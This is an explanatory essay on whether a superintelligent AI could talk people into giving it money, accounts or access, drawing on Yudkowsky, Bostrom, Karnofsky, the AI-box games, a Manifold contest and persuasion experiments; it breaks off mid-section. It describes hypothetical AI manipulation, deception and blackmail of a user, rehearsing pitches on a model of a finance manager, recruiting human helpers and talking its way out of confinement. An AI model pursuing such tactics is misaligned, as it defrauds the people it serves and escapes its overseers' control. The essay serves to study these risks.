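# Could a superintelligent AI talk people into giving it money, accounts or access?

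## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Some people who expect one also expect it to be dangerous, and they have to explain how a program on a server could harm anyone when it has no hands, bank account or legal standing. A common answer is that it could get people to use their own hands, bank accounts and legal standing on its behalf. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says an AI could find outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking" people. The page compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

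The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already put "social manipulation" among the abilities most useful to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, lists its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. Bostrom lists hacking and making money through economic work separately. The distinction matters here because a system that breaks into a bank's software, or earns a fortune by trading, has obtained resources without persuading anyone.

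The argument about talking has four steps:

1. Talk alone gets some people to hand over money, accounts or access.
2. Persuasive skill can rise well above the level of the best humans.
3. A system with that skill could reach enough of the people who hold what it needs.
4. It would choose to use the skill for that purpose.

The conclusion needs all four steps, and different evidence is relevant to each. The record of fraud is evidence about the first step. Cases where the fraudster used a chatbot are also evidence about the third, since they show what gets past banks and platforms, but they are almost no evidence about the fourth, because a human decided to commit the crime. Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders test the second step, and arguments about whether persuasion has a ceiling concern the same step at levels of skill nobody can yet test. The third step also depends on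 how payment checks, logins and approval rules work. The evidence on the fourth includes tests of what models do when manipulation would help them, and theoretical considerations such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, including resources.

The first three steps concern whether a system could do this, and the fourth concerns whether it would. Writers often address these questions separately. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, explicitly sets aside why AI systems might turn on people and argues only that they would win if they did. Karnofsky thinks that is reason enough to worry. He may be right, but his argument doesn't address the fourth step.

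### One request for money, made five ways

Suppose an AI assistant handles email and bookkeeping for Maya, who owns a bakery, and it needs £500 to rent computing power for a project of its own.

A superintelligent AI could get money through honest trade, for example by offering to prepare someone's tax return for £500 and doing the work properly. *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, describes an offer as a proposal to make someone better off if they agree, and a threat as a proposal to make them worse off if they refuse.

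Or the AI could ask her for a gift. It tells her what the project is, gives true reasons for thinking the project worthwhile and leaves her a week to consider. This is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as relying on transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny.

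A third assistant waits until eleven at night, on a day when the oven has failed. It reminds Maya of every favour it has done her, dwells on how ungrateful a refusal would be, and repeats the request until she pays to make it stop. Even if every factual statement it makes is true, it has manipulated her, because its method works by impairing her reasoning.

In the fourth version, the assistant falsely tells her that she owes a flour supplier £500 and gives her the details of an account that it controls. This is deception, a kind of manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs. In the fifth, it threatens to forward her private messages to her customers unless she pays. This is coercion, which means getting compliance by threats or by removing the target's options.

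Persuasion is the widest of these terms. It means changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not, so it includes the gift, the late-night campaign and the invented invoice. Manipulation is a kind of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues arrange the terms the same way. Trade and coercion fall outside all three because they change what Maya gets for saying yes or no, and she can still reason well about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who drew the same distinction. He wrote that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

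*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents sway one another, uses these terms differently. It treats deception as separate from persuasion, not as a type of it, because deception takes different skills: spotting what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. Under either definition, a system that wins policy debates by presenting many facts has not shown that it can run a con for six weeks.

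The lines between these categories are also less clear than the bakery example suggests. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each handles some ordinary cases poorly. Nagging isn't hidden, for example, so an account that defines manipulation as hidden influence doesn't cover the late-night assistant. The line between trade and manipulation can also be unclear. One view in the literature treats concealed intentions as the mark of manipulation. On that view, if Maya wrongly believes her £500 for the tax return goes to the software company, the assistant has manipulated her even though she got what she paid for.

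Telling an offer from a threat requires a baseline for how things would otherwise go. Kiener takes the standard example from Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is owed. An assistant that let the bakery's records fall into disorder and then proposed to sort them out for £500 would be hard to classify for the same reason.

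Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises together as ways for AI systems to recruit human allies. Which one an AI uses may hardly matter to someone worried about catastrophe, but it matters a good deal for judging evidence, because each needs a different ability and runs into different defences.

### Being able to and being inclined to

An AI system's capability is what it can bring about if it tries, measured by its effects on people. Its propensity is how often it tries to manipulate under given conditions, whether or not it succeeds. A locksmith who can open nearly every front door in the street but has never burgled a house has high capability and low propensity, while a teenager who tries every handle on the way home has far less skill but is much more likely to get into a house.

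Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how often the model Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how much it influenced participants. They gave the model a covert goal and either told it to use manipulative tactics or told it only not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the conversations about public policy, another language model checked the responses for tactics such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. On three of the four outcomes measured, both versions influenced participants more than a set of printed arguments did and did not differ significantly from each other, so how often a model attempts manipulation is a poor measure of how often it succeeds.

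The 8.8% is also limited evidence for the fourth step. It measures how often a model resorts to guilt or fear in pursuit of a goal the researchers assigned, so it doesn't show whether a model would take up such a goal unasked.

### How to read an effect in percentage points

Most experiments on persuasion report an average shift on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, had them chat with a human or AI persuader, and asked again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. If the control group ends at an average of 50 and the group that chatted with a persuader ends at 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. Comparing the groups excludes any change that comes from answering the same question twice.

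An average shift of eight points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that eight people in a hundred moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move. The difference may not matter to a political campaign, but it matters a great deal to an AI system trying to get money, because it would gain more from a few people who will hand over everything than from many who are mildly sympathetic.

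The same scale works for small sums. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, so one point equals one penny per person. The AI's effect was 21.3 points, meaning people who had talked to it gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group. This result does not show how the same people would respond to a request for £5,000.

Controls also differ between studies. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the control group read cards that already favoured one side, so the measured effect is what conversation adds to reading one-sided material. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups, so they can't be compared directly with results in percentage points.

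### What "superhuman" has to mean

People who disagree about superhuman persuaders often mean different things by the term. It can mean a system that persuades better than an average person, one that persuades better than the best experts under the same conditions, or one that can make anybody do anything.

Current systems already meet the first description in text conversation, and the best available evidence suggests they also meet the second. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They caution that their participants were survey volunteers talking to strangers, and that experienced salespeople or negotiators might have done better. The open question in the second step of the argument is how far a system could surpass the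 experts.

Nobody has demonstrated anything like the third ability. Sceptics of persuasive AI often argue against it, usually by naming an act that no words could bring about, and they may well be right. But the argument for the claim does not depend on this ability, because a system that needs £500 does not need to get it from Maya in particular.

Strictly, superhuman persuasion means the second of these, but at large scale the argument doesn't require that much. Suppose one person in a thousand, approached by a competent stranger, sends £500. A swindler who has twenty conversations a day will wait fifty days, on average, for a success. A system that holds a million conversations at the same success rate collects £500,000, with no more skill than the swindler. Karnofsky relies on numbers of this sort. Drawing on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power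 used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, and concludes that the danger does not require superintelligence.

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from history. Some humans have talked their way to the command of nations, so a modestly better persuader could back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. The post also reports a friend's objection that societies notice new tricks and push back in a way software does not. This objection also weakens the arithmetic above. By the millionth attempt, people would have heard warnings that the first target had not, and the rate of one in a thousand would probably fall. Making many attempts can therefore make up for a lack of skill only while the trick is new, and only when any target will do.

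### Money, credentials and permissions

£500 from Maya buys the same computing power as £500 from her neighbour, so an AI seeking money can gain by asking many people instead of relying on any one of them. Banks protect transfers with limits, delays on unusual payments and checks that the name matches the account. The recipient also needs an account, and banks ask for proof of identity to open one. An AI system has no such proof, so it would need a human helper, a stolen account or a way of being paid outside the banks.

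Account credentials are passwords, one-time codes and the digital keys that let one program into another. Social engineering is obtaining credentials, access or payments by deceiving people instead of breaking software. Unlike stolen cash, a stolen password stays with its owner, who may not notice the theft for months, but a password reset can make the stolen copy useless in a minute. Many services ask for a second proof of identity, and the strongest kind is a physical key, which the owner cannot read out over the phone.

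An organisational permission is authority to take actions such as approving a payment, running code on the company's machines or deciding who else gets access. Few people hold the valuable permissions, so skill at persuading one particular person matters far more than the ability to talk to a million strangers. Organisations protect themselves with spending limits, logs and second signatures. If each of two approvers would be persuaded one time in ten, and they judge independently, both would be persuaded one time in a hundred. The protection is much weaker if the second approver simply trusts the first.

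Reaching the right person is also an obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues note that great persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach", because authentication and verification systems guard the platforms where a conversation would have to happen. An assistant already working inside a company has passed that barrier. Its users may also have granted it permissions without any persuasion, because an assistant is more useful if it can pay invoices. Maya, for example, had given her assistant access to her email and her books before the question of £500 came up.

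Getting money, an account or access can also help an AI get the others. Access to an email account makes it easier to impersonate the owner, and permission to make payments is almost the same as having money. The AI doesn't always need to hold these things itself. Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property on an AI's behalf, and points out that authorities would find this hard to detect because everything would belong to a person on paper.

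## Arguments about how far persuasion can go

In a short dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2002, one speaker proposes keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only with its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that the AI would convince them to let it out. Yudkowsky wrote that a "transhuman" mind, meaning one that thinks faster and better than a human, could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Only the programmers can let this AI out, so it can't move on to somebody more gullible.

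Nick Bostrom also doubted that confinement would last. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as accepting that developers could limit an early system, for example by denying it internet access or robotic arms. But he did not expect to keep a "super-intelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever", partly because it might trick its human gatekeepers.

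Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect persuasive skill even in a system that starts without it. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his argument that one narrow ability can produce others, so an AI good at AI research could build social skills for itself. Bostrom also defines "superpowers" relative to the other agents around. This makes his claim more modest than Yudkowsky's, since a system can be far better than its rivals at winning support and still fail to persuade a particular stubborn guard.

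Neither claim includes much detail about how the persuasion would work. Most of that detail comes from later debate, much of it on internet forums, where the two sides often have different levels of AI ability in mind.

### Five levels of persuasive power

One scale from that debate has five levels, with the fourth split in two.

| Level | What the persuader can do | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
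| 1. Below human | Win people over less often than a friend or a decent salesperson | Very little |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesperson at a local car dealership | Whether a machine can do this without anything to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | Whether such leaders owed their success to skill or to circumstances |
| 4a. Many leaders at once | Do the same with huge numbers of people, using a different appeal for each | Whether the system could reach them, and how much tailoring adds |
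| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they can't explain | Whether any such means exist |
| 5. Complete control | Cause any action a human body can perform | Whether anything like this is possible through words or sounds |

Yudkowsky's phrase about taking over a mind belongs near the bottom of this table. Bostrom's description of winning support and steering people's actions fits level 3 or 4a. Many sceptics would accept level 3 or even 4a and object only to what comes after.

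On this scale, raising money from many strangers might take only level 2, while getting a particular engineer to break the rules would probably take level 3, and might fail even then. The experiment in which AI out-argued champion debaters suggests that current systems have passed level 2 when discussing policy in text, but it didn't test anything like recruiting someone to a cause.

### Reasons to expect very strong persuasion

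Some humans are already extraordinarily persuasive. Lyndon Johnson had a rare talent for winning over other politicians, and the musician Daryl Davis got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it. Every persuader fails with some people, but most people are probably susceptible to someone. A system that had learned the methods of all the best persuaders, and could tell which would work on each person, would succeed with more people than any of them did. It would therefore be superhuman at persuasion even if it used only existing techniques.

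This argument assumes that the methods still work when someone else uses them. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as talk. Davis is Black, and his willingness to sit down with Klansmen may have persuaded them as much as anything he said. The same sentence also has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or a computer. So a machine could probably combine some of what great persuaders do, but nobody knows how much.

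A system could also rehearse on a model of the person it wants to persuade. Suppose it is trying to get a finance manager to approve an unusual payment. It could use her public writing to build a model that predicts her reactions, try a thousand approaches on the model, and send her only the most promising one. A human salesperson has to learn from real refusals, each of which may lose a customer, but the system could make most of its mistakes on the model. It might also find conflicts between her wishes. For instance, if she wants to follow procedure but also wants to be the person who gets things done, it could frame the request to appeal to the second wish.

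If the AI rehearsed on a poor model of the manager, it would favour approaches that work on the model but not on her. Developers training a persuasive system face a related problem. They can check millions of mathematical answers automatically, but they have no easy way to check whether a reply has changed someone's mind, and a change may take weeks to appear. Some sceptics therefore expect persuasion to improve much more slowly than mathematics or programming. This is a good reason to doubt rapid progress at changing deep convictions, but a weaker one where money is concerned, because a company that trained a model to sell things to the public would know within minutes who had paid.

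Finally, the system could choose whom to approach. Some people who developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots went on to act on behalf of the chatbot's persona, and did themselves great harm. Such people are rare, and many were probably vulnerable beforehand, so their cases are weak evidence of how an average engineer would behave. But a system looking for helpers would look for people who are unusually easy to persuade.

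A likeable AI might bring together helpers with different skills who would not otherwise have trusted one another, and act as their go-between. Many human leaders do little more than this, so the AI would not need to be a mastermind.

The most useful helper might be the head of an AI company, because the company's models write code for many organisations and its chat services reach enormous numbers of people. Such a person has usually bet a career on AI turning out well and may be fond of a system the company built. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, writes that an AI might try to threaten political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AI systems. Recruiting a powerful helper would still be difficult, because the AI would have to win over or frighten someone who has good advisers.

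### Objections and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the most intelligent being in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way", he said. Caplan (2017) also called Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful" and bet against it, paying him $100 in return for a promise of $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 2030.

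Caplan is very probably right about the ten words. But his example, suicide, is the act people have the strongest reasons to refuse, and he gives the persuader only a few seconds. The example counts against level 5 and perhaps 4b. It has little bearing on lower levels, because someone whom no sentence could drive to suicide may still pay a false invoice.

The best argument for level 5 comes from machine learning. Researchers who know a neural network's internal parameters can make small changes to an input that make the network produce an output they choose. If human brains have similar weaknesses, some sequence of words or sounds might set off a specific action. That sequence would be hard to find because nobody can read off the parameters of a brain. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make those neurons sensitive to light and shine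 light on the exposed brain. Causing a seizure is also much cruder than getting someone to walk across a room and pick up an axe.

#### Text is a narrow channel

Intelligence can't always make up for having few options. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. An AI that can send only text may be in a similar position, because it learns little about the state of the listener's brain and has few ways to affect it.

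How much this matters depends on what the AI asks for. Controlling someone's exact movements would take far more information than a conversation provides. Getting a password takes much less, because a password is text that its owner already knows how to type. An AI can also convey more information than it could in 2002, because AI systems now speak and produce images and video, and a conversation can continue for months.

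#### People know they are talking to a machine

People may be harder to persuade when they know the speaker is a chatbot. Early film audiences are said to have ducked when a train came towards the camera. Modern films are far more realistic, but viewers don't run for the exit, because they know they are in a cinema. A user who feels bullied by a chatbot can also close the laptop, whereas someone who doesn't give their mother flowers on Mother's Day will find her still upset the next time they meet.

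An AI could pretend to be human. Sceptics answer that a convincing imitation is much harder to build than a working substitute. An electric car does the same job as a petrol car, but it would be extremely difficult to build one that a suspicious mechanic would mistake for a petrol car. This is a good argument about face-to-face meetings, or long relationships in which the target can keep asking for more evidence, but it is less convincing for a short exchange of messages, which gives the target little to inspect.

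Knowing that the speaker is a machine also protects only people who distrust machines. Many users already rely on chatbots for advice about important decisions, and knowing that a request comes from a machine may make it more credible to them.

#### Persuaders usually have something to offer

If most persuasion depends on giving people what they want, an AI with no money, body or social position starts at a serious disadvantage, however well it talks. A car salesman can offer a test drive, an employer a salary, and someone in a bar romance.

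Defenders of the idea reply that a very capable AI would have plenty to offer. It could give excellent advice or run a company better than any human manager, and people would do a great deal to keep its help. This may well be true, but it describes trade rather than persuasion. Some people use "superpersuasion" to include bribery and blackmail. At least one sceptic had thought the term meant talking alone, and dropped the objection on learning otherwise. If persuasion does mean only talking, the objection still holds for a system that has nothing to offer, but it weakens as the system becomes useful.

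#### Great persuaders had luck

Rasputin gained great influence over the Russian imperial couple, but they were unusually easy to influence. They believed he could heal their son's haemophilia, and the tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Less impressionable people at court saw his influence and murdered him. Carl Jung thought of Hitler as a mouthpiece for what many Germans already felt. If so, someone else might have filled the same role. If a general skill brought politicians to power, one would expect the same people to rise again and again in different political systems, but few have.

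A wider version of this objection is that persuasion may leave less room for skill than its enthusiasts think, because people are unpredictable and their circumstances keep changing. It may be less like chess, where the best players consistently beat everyone else, and more like noughts and crosses, where perfect play is so easy to learn that a superintelligence would play no better than a bright child. There is also a mathematical limit on how often any persuader can succeed with a perfectly rational target.

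Those who expect strong persuasion answer that preparation helps people take advantage of luck. Lenin failed for years before the First World War gave him an opportunity, and he had written about his plans long beforehand. An AI could also wait, or back several ambitious people at once. Circumstances make it hard to predict which attempt will succeed, but they don't prevent an AI from making many attempts over time. They are still a strong reason to doubt a plan that depends on converting a particular person by a particular date.

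#### Humans evolved to resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that evolution could not have made people gullible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that communication has to benefit both sides on average. If listening usually harmed the listener, natural selection would favour individuals who ignored what they heard. Chimpanzees mostly do ignore signals from others, and will not normally follow a human's pointing finger to find something. Humans could come to rely on one another's words only because they also became good at checking them. Mercier calls the result "open vigilance", meaning that people accept good arguments and trustworthy sources and are suspicious of the rest.

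The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that these habits evolved among people who knew one another. Human appetites also suited an earlier environment, and food companies now design crisps to exploit them. Mercier accepted the comparison but thought it supported his view. He said that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, despite plentiful cheap food. He also thought that people today go wrong more often by rejecting accurate information than by accepting falsehoods. For example, people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the correct account and dismissed it.

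This is a serious reason to doubt that clever wording alone can make people believe anything, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has earned trust. If Mercier is right, people will listen to a source with a good record and change their minds when they hear a strong argument. An assistant that had given a bakery owner sound advice for two years would have such a record, and a very capable system could often produce such an argument. People wrongly reject claims more often overall than they wrongly accept them, but a single wrong acceptance can still be expensive.

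Mercier's comments on AI itself are mostly about propaganda. In 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, he argues that another thousand articles on a subject would make little difference because attention is scarce and hardly anyone would read them. He adds that he knows much less about language models than about misinformation. He allows that personalised arguments could be more persuasive. He suggests that the philosopher Peter Singer would convince many more people if he could answer each reader's objections in person, but that readers wouldn't have the time. This limit on time and attention applies to an unknown AI approaching a stranger, but hardly to an assistant that someone already talks to every day.

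#### Rivals and targets push back

Politicians answer their opponents' campaign speeches, and companies advertise against one another. If one AI tried to persuade the public of something, other people could likewise use AI to argue against it. Individuals also resist persuasion, especially once they suspect that someone is trying to influence them.

Opposition of this kind depends on someone noticing the attempt. It should work well against a mass campaign, but a private request to one person may go unopposed. Other people can also add to the pressure. When one guest at a party urges another to have a drink, others may join in, and refusing gets harder as more of them do.

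### The AI-box games

One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue insists he could always say no, and is invited to test that claim. In the test, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who alone can release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI out.

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

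The first two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set, which he says he had already followed voluntarily. The AI player may say anything within the story but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper may argue well or badly, flatly refuse, or drop out of character, but has to keep talking. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer as proof of good intentions must accept that the AI has supplied one, but can still refuse to release it. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or a committee.

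Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out. He accepted as opponents only people who favoured confining an advanced AI in this way and who said they couldn't imagine it persuading them.

Other people took up the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage had already described the AI's task as "ridiculously easy". Tuxedage then changed the rules so that gatekeepers could no longer browse Facebook during the game or answer every message with "k". This made the conversation more realistic but took away two of the gatekeeper's simplest defences. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the gatekeeper released the AI.

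If these reports are honest, they show that a few hours of text conversation can change the minds of some people who intend to refuse and are allowed to do so without giving a reason. The people playing the AI had little time and nothing real to offer. A superintelligence would presumably do better under the same rules.

But the game is very different from real life. The gatekeepers knew they were talking to another person and that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. Some may have thought that losing made a better story, or that a published win for the AI would make others take the danger seriously. The secrecy makes it impossible to find out. A real guard can also end the conversation or fetch a colleague, while a gatekeeper who stops talking breaks the rules. Prisoners rarely talk their way out, even though they have much stronger reasons to try than any player of this game.

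The games can't provide a success rate either, because the players volunteered, there were few of them, and nobody knows how many losing AI players kept quiet. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One reader, Hal Finney, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firm the person's resolve was. This would have made a win more impressive, but it still wouldn't have shown what changed the gatekeeper's mind.

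### A month spent persuading one man

A later contest took place almost entirely in public. Manifold is a website where users bet play money on questions, and each question's creator usually decides how to settle it. In 2025 Manifold asked Yudkowsky how one might test for superhuman persuasion. He jokingly proposed a question that its creator would settle as NO unless an AI persuaded them to settle it as YES.

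Manifold's newsletter writer tried this in June with the site's users in place of the AI. He promised to try very hard to settle the market NO, and he allowed almost any method except violence and other crimes. About two hundred people bet.

Their early efforts failed. Some users threatened the owner with bad ratings, and others offered him Manifold's currency, which he already had plenty of. People promised cat pictures, a large game of hide-and-seek and supplies for an orphanage in Vietnam. One threatened to cut off his toes. The owner admitted that $10,000 in charitable donations would be enough if the donors would not otherwise have given the money, but at that stage nobody seemed likely to pay so much.

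The most persistent user, Tony, wrote to the market's owner every day, aggressively in one message and kindly in the next. They eventually met at a forecasting event, where Tony turned out to be pleasant. Tony had a bet with his son about the result, and the owner later said the bet was among the things that moved him most. On the last day, several users pledged donations and Tony made a final appeal. The owner fell asleep early, woke to a mass of messages and settled the market YES.

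The donations came to roughly $4,000, and he guessed that people might have given about half of it anyway. Looking back, he said he would have put the chance of settling YES at only 20% at the start. He made that estimate from memory and about his own behaviour, so it can't show how surprising the result was.

Readers had several objections. One argued that the owner's price was very low, and that a result anyone with $4,000 could decide revealed little about persuasion. The owner asked whether $50,000 or $500,000 would have been high enough. He also said he had not wanted to be completely immovable, because ignoring every message for a month would have made the contest pointless. His explanation supports another objection, that he had too much control over the result. Someone more stubborn could have run the same contest and drawn the opposite lesson. Another Manifold user did set up an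 identical market, warning that he would be harder to persuade.

Part of what happened was trade, because the donation was offered in exchange for a YES. Tony's messages and the story about his son were persuasion in the ordinary sense. The owner gave Tony most of the credit, but thought the money and the personal appeals worked better together than either would have alone. With one man and no control group, nobody can say how much each contributed.

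The owner mainly concluded that persuasion provokes resistance, because the people betting on NO worked harder whenever the other side did. The contest's design probably explains much of this, since it gave both sides a reason to campaign and let each see what the other was doing. Someone who receives a private request for money has no such team defending them. But few people face a month of coordinated effort by dozens of strangers, so the contest may also make ordinary people look easier to persuade than they are.

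He also concluded that the AI systems of the time were not superhuman persuaders. The contest could not have shown this, because it did not compare AI systems with people, although one reader suspected that ChatGPT had written some of Tony's messages. He also had little to lose by giving in. Settling the market YES disappointed some users and left him feeling guilty, but he lost no savings and gave nobody access to his accounts.

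## Experiments on opinions and charitable gifts

Unlike the Manifold contest, controlled experiments can compare AI systems with people, because they give both the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publishing their main analysis plans before collecting the data, which left them little room to pick out flattering results afterwards.

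### AI against practised persuaders

Three of the four experiments used the before-and-after opinion ratings described earlier, covering ten positions on British policy. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second exchange. The human experts competed for bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
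|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Random recruitment | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About five practice conversations each | 6.0 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week to study the issues | 5.9 |

The debaters' figure compares them with the AI in the same experiment, before any of them were coached. Pooling the opinion experiments gives the smaller lead of 4.6 points mentioned earlier. Despite their experience, the canvassers came no closer to matching the AI than the tournament winners did. Canvassers usually work face to face, so a text chat may have kept them from using many of their skills. The software also held back all the human persuaders by stopping them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type before their partner had replied. Fraudsters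 who work from scripts don't face these restrictions, so the AI's lead over them might be smaller.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. They reported doing so in 71% of the human conversations, and AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters'.

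The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers shortened the messages by setting a new target length every day. The next target is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations, the target becomes (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the model's final average down to 51.

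The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI. Some debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what it would have said at important moments. They still trailed the full-speed AI by 4.1 points, which made them about as persuasive as the slowed version.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main explanation is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims made in a conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its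 arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only 7.

This evidence is strong but indirect. Slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of claims together, and nobody varied the number of claims alone. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each could add a little, or a longer list could be more likely to include one that matters to the listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a good case. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already linked claim density to persuasion in experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, so the pattern at least doesn't depend on one group of debaters.

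Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is probably the most troubling result in the opinion experiments for someone worried about fraud, because a persuader who doesn't care about the truth can produce claims more easily. But participants lost nothing by believing a false claim about policy, so they had little reason to check.

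### Misleading advice in a paid quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had more reason to be careful. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for getting them right. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

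People working alone answered 70.2% of quiz questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude's bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as the humans' did, and people lost the payments for those answers. Quiz takers still answered most questions correctly, even though the persuader had every opportunity to argue and they weren't allowed to look anything up. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3 and included questions about finance, misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

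Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, with nearly all of the decline on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

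This is reassuring about an AI that lies often to the same person, but less so about one that gives honest advice for months before making a single dishonest request. When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers went along with it 88.6% of the time, and that rate didn't fall detectably over the ten questions.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that AI's advantage could come from confident language. Claude used words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", more often than the human persuaders did, and these words predicted which persuaders people followed. But in the later opinion experiments, AI used fewer such words than humans and was still more persuasive. Confident language may have helped Claude in short exchanges about quiz answers, but it can't explain AI's advantage in general.

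### From opinions to actions

Someone who becomes more favourable towards a cause may still do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore measured both attitudes and actions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They instructed the AI to persuade each participant to sign a petition without revealing that aim. To sign, the participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation.

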